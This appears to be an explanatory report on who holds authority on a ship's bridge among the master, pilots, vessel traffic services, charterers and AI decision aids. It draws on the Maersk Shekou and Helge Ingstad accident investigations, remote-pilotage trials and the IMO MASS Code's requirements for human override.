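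IMO's *Recommendations on training and certification and on operational procedures for maritime pilots* (2004, resolution A.960(23)) states that a pilot's presence does not relieve the master or the officer of the watch of their duties for the ship's safety. Both have a duty to support the pilot and to make sure someone monitors the pilot's actions at all times. Under the watchkeeping rules in the STCW Code, the international standard for seafarers' training, an officer of the watch who doubts the pilot's actions must ask the pilot to explain. If doubt remains, the officer must tell the master and take any action needed until the master arrives.

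National law can go further than a recommendation. Under section 326(3) of Australia's Navigation Act 2012, masters remain responsible for the "conduct and safe navigation" of a ship under pilotage, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Collision between container ship Maersk Shekou and tall ship STS Leeuwin II* (2025). So the pilot can direct the ship's movements, but the master is still responsible for how the pilot does it.

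American pilots stress their independence. MarineLink's *As Ships Get Bigger, Pilots Keep Maritime Commerce Flowing* describes a pilot who takes charge of the navigation, must prevent unsafe operations, and is independent of the shipowner's economic pressures and the master's control. This independence is compatible with the master's command if it means that the master may not dictate the pilot's judgement. IMO also recommends that pilots have the right to refuse a ship that endangers navigation or the environment.

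The Panama Canal is the usual exception. Its regulations give the canal's pilot control of the ship's navigation and movement, while elsewhere the master can take control back from the pilot.

Outside the canal, a master may question or countermand a pilot's order, or take over the con, when safety requires it. The SOLAS rule against restricting a master's safety decisions applies to "any other person", which includes a pilot. The master's own duty continues, so he or she must act on a danger that the pilot is not dealing with.

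To notice such a danger, the master must know what the pilot intends. UK P&I Club's *International Best Practices for Maritime Pilotage* warns that a master may lack the details to complete the passage plan until the pilot boards, when the ship may be an hour from its berth. The IMO wants the two to agree on plans and contingencies then, but to treat the plan as a preferred intention and be ready to depart from it. So a departure from the plan may not be a mistake, but the master can tell only if the pilot announces it.

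### The *Maersk Shekou*

On 30 August 2024, two pilots were bringing the 333-metre container ship *Maersk Shekou* into Fremantle, Western Australia, before dawn. The plan was to follow the entrance channel on a heading of 083°, then turn about 43° to port into the inner harbour. Instead, the ship went almost straight on. It dismasted the tall ship *Leeuwin II*, moored at the quay, and then hit the quay. Two of the tall ship's crew had minor injuries. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report does not mention AI, and the accident is evidence about how people share command.

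The ship had already breached several of the port's limits. Large container ships that were to be turned round on arrival could not enter the channel before sunrise, at 06:36, but this one entered at 06:09. The pilots had timed the arrival for first light, which had been the port's rule until about five months earlier. The limit for gusts was 25 knots (the port had mistakenly published 30), but they reached 40 at 05:25 and 43 at 06:15. All four tugs should have been secured to the ship at the channel entrance, but only two were.

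If the wind exceeded the limits after a pilot had boarded, the port's procedure required the pilot and master to decide together whether to continue, and then to ask the harbour master for permission. They did not ask, and the plan did not mark the abort point, the last place where the ship could turn back. That point was about a mile before the channel, or roughly six minutes from the entrance at the ship's speed.

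The ship's recorder shows how the turn then went wrong.

| Time | What happened | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 06:12:36 | The bow starts to drift to starboard, and the helmsman steers to port to hold the heading | The helmsman, who does not report it for almost two minutes |
| 06:13:40 | Where the turn should begin, the pilot orders a heading of 083° | Nobody notices that the order to turn is missing |
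| From 06:14:24 | The helmsman reports that the ship is swinging the wrong way with the wheel hard to port; the master suggests full ahead | The helmsman, the master and the pilot |
| 06:15:11 | The bow finally swings to port, and the helmsman steers to starboard to stop it at 083° | Only the helmsman knows which way the rudder is turned |
| 06:15:33 | The second pilot ends a phone call and asks "not turning?" | Both pilots see the problem but not its cause |
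| 06:16:21 | The helmsman steers to starboard again, for almost a minute | Nobody gives a new helm order |

The pilot had meant to order 10 degrees of port rudder, and later recalled doing so, but the recording contains only the order to steer 083°. The helmsman correctly kept following that order while the pilot used the tugs and engine to turn the ship the other way.

For a moment the turn must have looked normal on the rate-of-turn indicator. The pilots' procedures recommended a radius of 0.75 nautical miles. The rate of turn is the speed divided by the radius, so at 7.1 knots the ship needed to turn at about 9 degrees a minute, which it reached at 06:15:11. It needed to hold that rate for almost five minutes, but the helmsman stopped the turn within seconds. The rudder indicator would soon have shown that the wheel was turned the wrong way. Everyone on the bridge could see both instruments.

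Everyone who might have caught the error was busy or lacked information. The ship was going faster than intended, so the pilot had decided to start the turn before the charted point. He or she had told nobody, so the master and chief mate did not know when to expect the order. The crew was securing the last tug just as the turn was due, which added to the pilot's radio traffic. The second pilot, whose job was to monitor the first, was on the phone to a colleague ashore about how the pilots would leave the ship. About ten minutes earlier, that colleague had discussed the approaching squall with the port's traffic service but had not passed the warning on.

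The ATSB concluded that the missing order, poor monitoring, the phone call and the late fourth tug contributed to the accident. It did not conclude that the early entry or the squall contributed, although the squall very likely added to the pilot's workload. In four simulations after the accident, Fremantle pilots made the turn in similar wind. The simulations show that the turn was possible, but not that it was easy, because the pilots knew what was coming.

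### Speaking up in time

A master's intervention has to address the right problem as well as come early enough. When the *Maersk Shekou* would not turn, its master suggested more engine power, and the pilot accepted at once. The suggestion was reasonable, because more power pushes more water past the rudder. But soon afterwards the rudder was working against the turn, and the master had not noticed.

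By 06:15:47, *Leeuwin II* was less than a ship's length ahead. The second pilot ordered full astern at 06:16:15, and the engine took 34 seconds to reach full power in reverse. In that time the ship travelled about 110 metres and slowed only from 7 knots to 5.7. The first pilot was directing the tugs while the second gave orders for the engine, thrusters and anchor, without a formal handover of the con. The ATSB accepts that they supported each other, but while they were busy with these orders, neither gave the helmsman a new heading, so the old one stayed in force.

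Smirnov, a master mariner with more than 18 years in command, argues in *Pilot–Master Interaction* that the most dangerous situations are often those in which several people see a risk and nobody takes the authority to act. The pilot assumes that the master agrees, and the master assumes that the pilot has the matter in hand. This is an opinion piece without data, but it fits the handling of the wind at Fremantle well. The master and pilots discussed the wind readings several times. The leader of the mooring team rang the traffic service to ask whether the ship was still coming, and the operator was reassured because the pilot had not raised a concern. Smirnov's account fits the steering error less well, since only the helmsman knew what the rudder was doing, and the helmsman did not know that the pilot wanted to turn.

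Silent disagreement and ignorance of the pilot's plan need different remedies. To avoid silent disagreement, the pilot and master can agree before the channel on a wind speed at which they will wait outside, so that neither has to challenge the other's judgement in a squall. To keep the master informed, the pilot can announce the next turn before ordering it, such as "port 10 when the bow passes South Mole". If the order does not come, the master has a reason to speak within seconds. Speaking up is a much smaller step than taking the con, which would deprive the ship of the pilot's local knowledge when it is most needed.

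### The pilot's own screen

Pilots often bring their own navigation display, the portable pilot unit (PPU). The Fremantle unit consists of a tablet, navigation software and antenna pods, which the second pilot sets up on the bridge wing. The pods measure the ship's heading very accurately and independently of the ship's compass. The bridge team works from the ship's radars, satellite receiver and electronic charts, and sees the pilot's display only if the pilot shows them the tablet.

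Comparing two independent sources can expose errors in either. On the *Maersk Shekou*, the ATSB found that the PPU's heading differed from the ship's gyrocompass by one degree, and found no other appreciable difference. The pilots knew about the difference and said they had allowed for it, and the ATSB did not attribute the accident to it. On a ship of that length, though, a one-degree change in heading moves the bow about 6 metres sideways relative to the stern. One of the heading changes the pilot ordered in the channel, from 084° to 085°, was also one degree.

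Two displays may differ much more in the future positions they predict than in the current position they show. Suppose the master's screen extends the ship's current course in a straight line, while the pilot's assumes that the ship will keep turning at its current rate. At 7.1 knots and 9 degrees a minute, the predicted positions are almost 70 metres apart after two minutes, or more than one and a half times the width of the *Maersk Shekou*. The master's screen would show the ship heading for the quay while the pilot's showed the turn going well. At 06:15:11 the straight line would have been more accurate, but only because the helmsman was about to stop the turn, which neither calculation could have taken into account.

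In this example, a pilot and master who knew what each display assumed could quickly explain why the predictions differed. If a machine-learning model produced one of the predictions, they might not find the reason in time. They would do better to check the rudder, the rate of turn and the view ahead than to argue about which display was right.

A backup may also be missing when needed. Fremantle's pilots were supposed to bring two complete units on a job like this one, but they left the second set of antenna pods behind.

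### A pilot ashore

Remote pilotage moves the pilot to a control centre on land. *From Ship to Shore* (Sharma, Praetorius and colleagues, 2025) traces early versions to the 1960s, when people ashore guided ships by radar and radio. Remote pilotage spares pilots the dangerous climb between a pilot boat and a moving ship. RISE (2024), a Swedish research institute, expected savings from fewer pilot-boat trips and possibly shorter waits for ships.

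In January 2019, Finland's government proposed letting a pilotage company apply to the transport agency for authorisation to guide ships remotely in channels that require a pilot, according to PortNews' *Remote pilotage to be allowed in Finland* (2019). Sweden has taken a more exploratory approach. The Swedish Maritime Administration finished a project in April 2026 that covered procedures, skills, risks, regulations and demonstrations of the technology.

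Denmark's maritime authority, Søfartsstyrelsen, requires permission for any trial without a pilot aboard, under its order *Bekendtgørelse om forsøg med landbaseret lodsning*. According to The Maritime Executive's *Denmark Approves World's First Trial of "Remote Pilotage"* (2025), pilots in Randers were to guide about 50 transits through the Kattegat and the western Baltic in an 18-month trial that began in May 2025, all on voyages where pilotage is not compulsory. A human pilot still gives the advice, using the ship's speed, position, course and other data, which come from its voyage data recorder, according to Gibson in *Denmark to trial first data-driven remote pilotage solution*.

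The partners, the pilotage provider DanPilot and the technology company Danelec, said at the start that the method would not compromise safety. No results appear to be public yet, and 50 transits are too few to establish that claim. Even if none ended in an accident, the true accident rate could plausibly be as high as 6%. The trial can show whether the data links work and whether pilots and masters understand each other. DanPilot is already planning beyond the trial. Its *Technical Solution for Remote Pilotage Communication and Data Integration* (2026) announces an intended agreement on secure, prioritised links between ships and DanPilot's control centre.

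Some of the clearest reservations about remote pilotage come from pilots who are learning to do it. Sharma and colleagues interviewed six at a Scandinavian port in late 2024, every qualified remote pilot it had. One said that on board you notice immediately when the wind rises, while ashore it takes time to understand what has happened. He also feared that it would be hard to tell from land when a ship has a small rudder, which a pilot on board soon recognises from how the ship steers. Another could not tell whether he was making a mistake or the data were wrong. A third felt that watching numbers on a screen left much of his skill unused. Six pilots at one port are too few to represent the profession, and some of the difficulties they described were ones they expected rather than ones they had experienced.

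The pilots also suggested remedies, and one wanted live copies of the ship's radar, charts, engine panel, rudder indicator and rate of turn. A rudder reading ashore might have helped at Fremantle, where a remote pilot with no other tasks could have seen the wheel go to starboard. But a shore pilot who doubts the data has to ask the bridge, as one of the six said he does, which means relying on the people he is supposed to be checking. A pilot on board can look out of the window. After the *Maersk Shekou* hit the tall ship, the second pilot went back and forth to the bridge wing to check the tugs and the distance to the quay.

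*Digital pilotage and the need for its appraisal*, a legal article on the Danish case, argues that digital pilotage is still pilotage, but finds it uncertain whether existing law can accommodate it. A pilot on the bridge can give orders directly to the helmsman and watch the wheel move, but a digital pilot, working from ashore, will normally have to persuade the master or the officer of the watch to give them. This returns much of the con to the ship's officers. It makes it clearer that the master decides, but it also leaves the master to handle the ship in waters that the pilot knows better. If the link fails during a turn, the master has to finish it alone, so the two need to agree beforehand how to do that.

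## What can a vessel traffic service require of a ship?

A pilot helps one ship at a time, while the operators of a vessel traffic service (VTS) monitor a whole area for a public authority. They may see a conflict between two ships that neither crew has noticed, but they usually know less than the master about how a ship handles. International rules therefore let them organise the traffic, for example by deciding which ship waits, but leave each ship's handling to its master.

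### Where ships have to take part

The IMO's *Vessel Traffic Services* explains that, under regulation 12 in chapter V of SOLAS, a government may make the use of a VTS compulsory only within its territorial sea, which is at most 12 nautical miles wide. Further out, a VTS can rely on voluntary participation or support a routeing or reporting system that the IMO has adopted. IALA, the international body for lighthouses and other navigation aids, cautions in *Provision of a VTS* (2021) that a government may have to consider its legal basis for any enforcement there.

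*The Merchant Shipping (Vessel Traffic Monitoring and Reporting Requirements) Regulations 2004* require masters of British ships and of ships bound for British ports to follow the rules of certain European vessel traffic services even outside the 12-mile territorial sea.

### Information, warning, advice and instruction

Under the IMO's current guidelines, resolution A.1158(32) of December 2021, ships should take account of information, advice and warnings from a VTS, and comply with its instructions unless safety or protection of the marine environment requires otherwise. An operator can make clear whether a message is information, advice, a warning or an instruction by starting it with a single word, called a "message marker".

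The definitions below come from IMO's *Vessel Traffic Service (VTS) Standard Phrases (including Emergency Services and Allied Services)*. The sample messages adapt its phrases to the imaginary bulk carrier approaching port in fog as a ferry leaves.

| Marker | What it conveys | Sample message | What the master must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Observed facts | "Information. Ferry leaving berth at 0540." | Decide whether it matters |
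| Warning | A danger | "Warning. Fog bank ahead of you." | Pay attention at once, then decide |
| Advice | A recommendation | "Advice. Advise you pass south of the ferry." | Consider it carefully, then decide |
| Instruction | A requirement backed by regulation | "Instruction. You must wait for the ferry to cross ahead of you." | Comply, or report a safety reason for not complying |

Saving fuel and keeping to the charterer's timetable are not valid reasons to refuse an instruction from a vessel traffic service, and the SOLAS rule that protects the master's decisions does not cover them either.

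Without a marker, the bridge team may have to guess whether a message is a binding order or advice. The IMO's list allows an operator to say "Do not overtake" after any of the four markers, so the same phrase can be either. The list leaves the use of markers to the speaker's discretion, but IALA considers it best practice for a VTS to use them every time.

Under IALA's *Operational Procedures for Delivering VTS* (2024), permission to leave a berth means that the VTS thinks the movement is safe on the information it has. The master may still decide to stay, but a refusal can be an instruction. For departures, a VTS therefore has something close to the one-way veto discussed earlier for company offices.

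### Results and manoeuvres

IMO's *Guidelines for Vessel Traffic Services* (1997), which the 2021 guidelines replaced, allowed an operator's instructions to specify only a result, leaving the course and engine orders to the master or pilot. IALA's current guidance keeps much of this principle by telling operators not to use rudder or engine commands such as "Hard to Starboard". The older phrase list is less consistent with the principle, since it includes "Advise you stop engines".

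This is because a master who has to let the ferry cross ahead can slow down, stop or turn away, and the operator may not know that the ship steers badly below 5 knots or has a tug alongside.

An instruction that states only a result can still leave the master little choice, especially if the result is an arrival time. The IMO's list includes a phrase for requiring a ship to reach a waypoint at a set time because its berth is clear. Suppose the bulk carrier is 42 miles from the waypoint at 03:00 and must be there at 06:00. The ship has to average 14 knots, even though nobody has ordered a speed. If the master slows to 9 knots because of fog, the ship arrives at 07:40, and he has a safety reason to report for the delay.

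Software can save a good deal of fuel by matching many ships' arrival times to berths at once. In another invented case, a ship 168 miles away burns 35 tonnes of fuel a day at 14 knots. It would arrive in 12 hours, but the berth won't be free for 14. At 12 knots it arrives on time, and by the cubic rule described earlier it burns about 12.9 tonnes on the passage instead of 17.5.

The saving depends on predicting when the previous ship will leave. If the berth becomes free an hour early and the software moves the slot earlier when the bulk carrier is halfway, the master has six hours to cover 84 miles and needs to return to 14 knots to arrive on time. At that distance, the VTS will normally have no power to require the higher speed, though the charterer may have.

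### Predicting conflicts

Much of an operator's work is noticing which of many ships needs attention. Conflict-prediction software extends the tracks of pairs of ships to find their closest point of approach (CPA). Anomaly detection compares a ship's movement with what is normal for the area, so it may flag a ship heading for shallow water even when no other traffic is nearby.

*LEAS*, by Stach and Koch, describes a German demonstrator that combines learned patterns with fixed rules. It divides the sea into hexagonal cells and uses past AIS data to learn the usual courses and speeds in each one. A ship outside the usual range triggers an alert, which the rules can downgrade. For example, a vessel that leaves a traffic lane towards a wind farm triggers an alert, but a rule downgrades it if the vessel is there to maintain the wind farm. Because people wrote these rules, an operator can trace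 why an alert appeared. The program also transcribes radio calls so that it can take account of an agreement between two ships on how to pass.

This method inevitably produces some false alarms. If the usual range covers 95% of normal behaviour, about three of every 60 ships behaving normally will look unusual at any moment. The developers expect their rules to remove many of these alerts, but they give no false-alarm rate. They report that the program detected every hazardous situation in the project's own simulated scenarios. The simulator supplied AIS data, so this result doesn't show how the program would handle a ship that isn't transmitting, although the program is also designed to accept radar data. Operators from Travemünde and Warnemünde were still testing the program when the paper appeared in March 2025.

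Other software could suggest manoeuvres for a ship. *What If Simulation to support VTS* (Kleinert, 2026) proposes that an operator who receives a suggestion, such as a speed increase of 5 knots, should first simulate it on a copy of the traffic picture. The simulation might well catch a bad suggestion, but telling the ship to go 5 knots faster would still prescribe the manoeuvre. The operator could instead tell the ship to pass a waypoint before a ferry does, and the master could object if that was unsafe.

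Official guidance on AI in vessel traffic services is at an early stage. In *Response to the review and update G1178* (2026), IALA's VTS committee wrote that it knew of no AI projects or studies in IALA's field. The paper on the German demonstrator had appeared a year earlier. The committee added that operators may need to learn how AI systems produce recommendations and where probabilistic models fail.

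### What operators made of an assistant

*Evaluation of a Digital Assistant Concept for Vessel Traffic Service Operators* (Praetorius, Lundberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator study in which four experienced Swedish operators worked with what looked like an automated assistant. Researchers controlled it from another computer, so the study did not test a working AI. The assistant reported events such as a lost AIS signal, suggested responses and offered to send messages to ships.

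The operators thought the assistant could help when they were very busy, but they disagreed with some of its suggestions and couldn't tell what information they were based on. While one operator was dealing with a ship that was dragging its anchor, he ignored an alert that he had not looked at another area for 20 minutes. All four preferred to warn ships by radio, because hearing a voice helps them judge whether the bridge crew has understood. One pointed out that the wrong person on a bridge might simply press "acknowledge".

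The study is useful evidence about design, but it is too small to show how often operators would follow bad suggestions. It also did not cover how masters would respond to advice that originated with a machine.

### What the master hears

Radio gives the operator clues about the bridge, but the master may not know that a program produced the advice he hears. Suppose a program calculates a 60% chance that the bulk carrier and the ferry will pass within half a mile, assuming that the ferry takes its usual route, and suggests that the bulk carrier slow to 8 knots. The operator says, "Advice. Reduce speed to eight knots." The master hears a person who speaks for the port. He doesn't hear the 60% or learn that the advice depends on the ferry's route, so he has no reason to ask about the route, even if he has just heard the ferry's captain announce a different one.

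The marker shows the master that he may refuse the advice, but not how reliable it is. Operators could add the source in a few words: "Information. Computer predicts ferry will cross ahead of you. Ferry has not confirmed." The IMO's phrases already provide a model, including one that begins "According to my radar". Another lets an operator ask how a ship obtained its position, and a master could reasonably ask the same sort of question about a prediction.

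Operators may also find it hard to withhold a suggestion they doubt. IALA expects centres to keep radio and sensor data long enough for accident investigators to retrieve them. If an operator dismisses an alert and a collision follows, investigators may find the alert in the recording. Passing on a needless suggestion only delays a ship by a few minutes, and probably nobody asks why. The operator who ignored the reminder shows that people don't always give in to such pressure, but he risked nothing because he was in a simulator.

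The master has his own reason to comply, because the service that advises him can also report him. The IMO's list includes the sentence "Your actions will be reported to Authorities." A doubtful prediction could therefore determine the ship's speed even though two people were free to reject it. Neither the German nor the Swedish project measured how often this would happen.

### The *Helge Ingstad* and the *Sola TS*

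A VTS can also do too little. Early on 8 November 2018, the Norwegian frigate *Helge Ingstad* collided with the tanker *Sola TS* in the Hjeltefjord, in an area that Fedje VTS monitored. The tanker had just left the Sture oil terminal with about 625,000 barrels of crude oil and a pilot on board. The frigate carried 137 people, seven of them on watch on the bridge, according to The Maritime Executive's *Helge Ingstad Collision* (2019). Seven of the frigate's crew had minor injuries, and the ship partly sank near the shore. The case involved people and conventional equipment, not AI.

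The frigate was receiving AIS signals but not transmitting its own. USNI News' *Report on 2018 Collision of Norwegian Warship Helge Ingstad* (2019) explains that neither Fedje VTS nor the tanker could therefore identify it immediately on their screens. Other users of the fjord relied mainly or only on AIS. gCaptain's *KNM Helge Ingstad sinking* gives the investigators' preliminary account of what followed.

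| Time | What happened | What people believed |
|---|---|---|
| About 02:40 | The frigate reports to Fedje VTS as it enters the area | The VTS knows that the frigate is coming south |
| About 03:45 | The tanker leaves the terminal with its deck lights on, while the frigate's officers change watch | The frigate's officers take the lights for a stationary object near the shore |
| About 03:58 | The tanker's pilot asks the VTS which ship is approaching | The VTS replies that it has no information |
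| Just before 04:00 | The VTS tells the pilot that the ship may be the *Helge Ingstad*, and he calls the frigate and asks it to turn to starboard at once | The frigate's officer thinks the call comes from another northbound ship, and says he must first pass the object to starboard |
| 04:01 | The frigate turns too late, and the ships collide | |

According to Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Part one report on the collision on 8 November 2018* (2019), the vessel traffic service (VTS) had not followed the frigate KNM Helge Ingstad's passage down the fjord. The plotting and alarm functions in its monitoring system did not suit the work well enough. The VTS did not give the two ships the information they needed in time, or organise the traffic so that they could pass safely. The investigators also found failings on both ships' bridges and in the organisations behind them. They made 15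 safety recommendations, according to gCaptain's *KNM Helge Ingstad collision*.

A binding instruction in the last two minutes might not have saved the frigate. Its officer refused to turn to starboard because he believed he would hit something. That was a safety reason, so the exception for instructions would have covered it, even though his belief was wrong. He needed to know that the lights to starboard belonged to a tanker that was moving towards him.

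The VTS could have given him this information much earlier. By 03:45 both ships had reported to it. The frigate, moving at about 17 knots, was then more than 4 miles from where they collided, but it was less than a mile away when the pilot asked for its name. One message to each bridge at 03:45 would have left both masters free to choose their own manoeuvres, with a quarter of an hour to do so.

Better software might have prompted that message, but only if it tracked the frigate by radar and kept its name attached to the echo. In 2009 a Swedish operator saw an unusual radar track without AIS data and assumed it was a fishing vessel. It was the chemical tanker *Maria M*, which ran aground, according to Praetorius and colleagues. A program that relied only on AIS would have missed both ships. An alarm at Fedje could also have come late, because a tanker turning away from its berth has no steady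 course from which to predict its path.

In its current procedures, IALA warns that a ship leaving its berth in this way may surprise others nearby while its own crew is distracted, and suggests that the VTS give the ship traffic information before it sails. IALA also tells operators not to encroach on the master's responsibility for navigation, which might make a cautious operator hesitate to speak. That is a reason to be careful with instructions, but telling two ships about each other takes no decision away from either master.

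## Whose judgment prevails when recommendations conflict?

On a crewed conventional ship, the master has the final say when advisers disagree about safety. The master may reject advice from the company's planner, the charterer's routing service, the pilot and the bridge software, even when all four agree. The main limits are that the master must comply with COLREG and must follow a VTS instruction unless safety or the marine environment requires otherwise. The master has much less say on commercial matters, and normally needs a safety reason to override the charterer's choice of port or ocean route.

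Whose view prevails in practice seems to depend on how much time there is. Over several days, the office and the charterer can see what caution costs and ask the master to explain it. When only minutes remain, the person already giving the helm orders, often the pilot, has the advantage. Nobody appears to have counted how such disagreements end, so the last column of this table is inferred from the cases described earlier.

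| Disagreement | Who may decide | Whose view tends to win |
|---|---|---|
| Ocean route, with no safety issue | Charterer | Charterer |
| Ocean route through dangerous weather | Master | Charterer or office, unless the master has evidence for a detour |
| Course or speed with a pilot on board | Master, although the pilot gives the orders | Pilot |
| Which ship goes first in a VTS area | VTS, if it gives an instruction | VTS |
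| A manoeuvre proposed by software | Officer of the watch, under the master | Unknown |

### Two routes across the North Pacific

A master with two opposing recommendations may be better placed than a master with only one. Cyprus Shipping News' *Safety Trumps Savings* describes a bulk carrier, able to carry roughly 33,000 tonnes, bound from North America to Qingdao, China, one December. The story comes from Fleetweather, a routing company, and concerns its own advice, with no mention of AI.

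The charterer's routing service recommended the great circle route through the Unimak Pass in the Aleutian Islands and across the Bering Sea. On 3 December it told the master to expect winds up to force 7 and waves up to 5 metres on the way to the pass. Fleetweather recommended a route south of the islands. It calculated that this would take 18 hours longer at the same engine power, although elsewhere in the article it gives the difference as a day or more. At the fuel and hire rates in the earlier example of a storm detour, 18 hours would cost about $27,000.

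Fleetweather thought the northern route was too rough for a ship of this size. Its weather maps show winds above 40 knots and waves of 6 to 7 metres near the pass, and at times 7 to 8 metres in the Bering Sea. Fleetweather also argued that a ship already in heavy weather has fewer safe ways to avoid the next storm, and that each change of course or speed makes its future position harder to predict. The southern route left room to go further south. The master chose it and later passed south of Japan to avoid more bad weather.

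The ship arrived 13 minutes before Fleetweather's estimate, but the company made that estimate when it recommended the final change of route, so the arrival time is little help in judging the original advice. The charterer's service does not give its side, and nobody knows how the ship would have fared in the north. The wave maps support the master's choice, though they come from weather models rather than measurements on board.

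Fleetweather accepts that a northern route can be right when the first week looks calm, because the ship can still turn away if the later forecast worsens. This suggests that any master with two conflicting routes could usefully ask which one would still let the ship switch to the other.

The master could legally have refused the northern route without Fleetweather's support, but its second opinion probably made refusing easier. It also gave the owner a forecast for the relevant dates, which was missing in the *Hill Harmony* case. A charterer claiming for the lost time could have pointed to its own forecast of 5-metre waves, but would have struggled to show that the master had no rational reason to go south.

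### Twelve minutes to a collision

In a hypothetical port approach, a loaded bulk carrier is heading north at 12 knots in clear weather, with a pilot on board. A ferry 6 nautical miles away, about 27 degrees off the starboard bow, is heading south-west at 20 knots. The ships are closing at 30 knots and the ferry's compass bearing is steady, so they will collide in 12 minutes (6 ÷ 30 × 60) unless one of them changes course or speed. Four messages reach the master almost at once.

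| Message | Force | Under COLREG |
|---|---|---|
| Company planner: keep to 12 knots for the berth | A request, and even an order could not restrict a safety decision | Leads to a collision if the ferry also carries on |
| VTS: "Advice. Reduce speed to eight knots." | The master must consider it and may refuse | Allowed, but the ferry may not notice the change |
| Pilot: increase to 14 knots and pass ahead of the ferry | The crew would normally carry out the order, but the master may countermand it | The ship should avoid crossing ahead if circumstances allow |
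| Bridge system: turn 30 degrees to starboard | None beyond that of a recommendation | Complies if there is enough deep water |

Rule 15 of COLREG requires the bulk carrier to keep out of the ferry's way, because the ferry is on its starboard side. Rule 16 requires the carrier to take early and substantial action. Under Rule 17, the ferry must at first keep its course and speed. Port authorities can make special rules for their own waters, and some give deep ships in a channel priority over other traffic. The pilot would know of any such rule, but none applies in this example.

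The next table shows how far apart the ships would pass if the bulk carrier took up its new course or speed at once. The distances are calculated with the CPA formula given earlier.

| Time left when the ship acts | Turn 30° to starboard | Turn 60° to starboard | Slow to 8 knots | Increase to 14 knots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 1.15 miles | 2.27 miles | 0.41 miles | 0.17 miles |
| 9 minutes | 0.86 miles | 1.70 miles | 0.30 miles | 0.13 miles |
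| 6 minutes | 0.57 miles | 1.14 miles | 0.20 miles | 0.08 miles |
| 3 minutes | 0.29 miles | 0.57 miles | 0.10 miles | 0.04 miles |

In the first minute, the master confirms that the ferry's bearing is steady and checks the depth to starboard. He can leave the planner's message unanswered. He should ask the pilot why he wants to pass ahead, because the pilot may know something that is missing from the software's data, such as that the ferry always turns at the next buoy. If so, the VTS or the ferry's crew can confirm it in a few seconds. Without such a reason, the pilot's plan would take the bulk carrier across the ferry's bow at about 300 metres.

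The master then has to decide which ship passes ahead. Slowing down and turning to starboard both let the ferry go first, so he can combine the advice from the VTS and the bridge system. He cannot combine either with the pilot's plan, because a compromise between slowing to 8 knots and increasing to 14 might leave the ship at about 11 or 12, almost exactly the speed that leads to a collision.

If the master wants to pass at least a mile from the ferry, the 30-degree turn is enough only if the ship begins it within the first minute and a half. That is very little time to question a pilot, hear the answer and give an order. The turn takes the ship about 1.1 miles to starboard of its track before the ferry passes. If there is shallow water a mile to starboard, the ship could make the same turn and slow to 8 knots. It would then move only about 0.8 miles to starboard and pass the ferry at about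 1.3 miles, although a real ship would need more room because it takes time to slow down.

By the third minute, the 30-degree turn gives only 0.86 miles. A master who was in his cabin when the officer called might only now be ready to decide, judging by the average estimate in the Gdynia survey. If the pilot still wants to pass ahead and has given no good reason, the master has to countermand the order or take the con. He should also tell the ferry and the VTS what he is doing, but he should not wait for their replies before turning.

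By the sixth minute, the bulk carrier has to turn 60 degrees to get the clearance that 30 degrees would have given at the start. The ferry's officers may also have decided to act, which Rule 17 allows once it becomes clear that the bulk carrier is not giving way as it should. The master can therefore no longer assume that the ferry will keep its course and speed. If the bulk carrier slowed to 8 knots and the ferry slowed to 12, each to let the other go first, they would pass only about 100 metres apart, which is less than the length of many merchant ships.

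After about six minutes and forty seconds, even the 60-degree turn would leave less than a mile between the ships. A loaded bulk carrier also needs time to start turning and much longer to slow down, so the deadlines are earlier in practice. The ferry must act once the bulk carrier can no longer avoid a collision by itself, but by then the bulk carrier's master depends on the judgement of someone on the ferry's bridge.

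The result could change if the VTS instructed the bulk carrier to let the ferry pass first, because the pilot's preference would not be a sufficient reason to refuse. If fog kept the ships from seeing each other, COLREG would require both to take avoiding action in good time, and neither could expect the other to keep clear. The advice to slow down would then carry more weight, because each ship must proceed at a safe speed for the conditions.

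### What the MASS Code gives the master

The MASS Code also puts one person in charge. IMO (2026) adopted the code in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. It is not mandatory and applies to certain cargo ships with autonomous or remotely operated functions. Each ship should have a human master who is responsible for its safe operation and has the means to intervene, however much of the work the software does. The master may be at a remote operations centre (ROC), but should be on board if anyone else is. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, with only one responsible at any time.

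The Code is weaker on overriding authority. It lists "maintenance of the principle" among the matters a company should consider when writing procedures for the safety and well-being of its personnel. This would be weak protection on its own, but the Code supplements the ISM Code, which still requires the company to give the master overriding authority.

SOLAS already makes the master of a conventional ship responsible for planning the voyage. The MASS Code adds that a navigation system should not be able to use or change a voyage plan until the master has checked and approved it. If the system produces the plan itself, it should present it in a form that lets the master do so.

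Once the master has approved the route, the system may follow it within set limits and take action to avoid collisions. It should alert the master if conditions require it to leave the plan. In the port approach, an autonomous system could therefore start the starboard turn without further approval, and a master who disagreed would have to override it.

The Code calls for an override that is simple to use, independent of the system it controls and able to give a person control immediately. It should work from anywhere a person can control the navigation. People who may have to take over should have "ample time" to understand the situation, but the Code does not specify how many minutes. In the port approach, a master who took more than a minute and a half could no longer have used the smaller turn to keep a mile from the ferry.

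VTS operators and pilots count as "third parties", which the Code defines as people or organisations that deal with the ship but are not involved in its operations. The Code calls for reliable communication between them and the ROC but does not rank their views against the master's, so existing maritime law determines when the master must follow those views. COLREG also still applies. If the ferry in the example were autonomous, it would have no special privileges, and the bulk carrier would still have to keep clear of it.

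### Does the Code cover ordinary advice?

More automation alone does not make a conventional ship autonomous. The preamble's criterion is autonomous or remotely operated technology "augmenting or replacing" work the crew would otherwise do. It is fairly easy to recognise when technology replaces a lookout, but almost any useful decision aid could be said to augment the crew's work.

The definitions do not make the distinction much clearer. The Code calls a system autonomous if it is designed and verified to determine "control actions" without human intervention under specified conditions. A control action can be acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision or carrying it out. On a literal reading, this could include a camera system that identifies ships or a program that compares thousands of routes, even if an officer makes the final choice.

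The Code's application clause covers only cargo ships with systems that enable autonomous or remote operation, and only where the flag state considers compliance with other rules impracticable or insufficient. A ship with a full bridge team can receive a recommended route by email and still comply with SOLAS, COLREG and the watchkeeping rules in the usual way. Ordinary advice to such a ship is therefore probably outside the Code, although the flag state has to decide.

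According to DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026), the Code can apply to a single autonomous or remote function even when a crew on board performs the others. Three versions of the bridge system in the port approach show where the Code might begin to apply.

| What the system can do | Probable position |
|---|---|
| Display the 30-degree turn and wait for an officer to act | Outside the Code |
| Start the turn unless an officer cancels it within 20 seconds | Inside, if the flag state finds other rules insufficient |
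| Let somebody ashore change the ship's course directly | Inside as remote operation, on the same condition |

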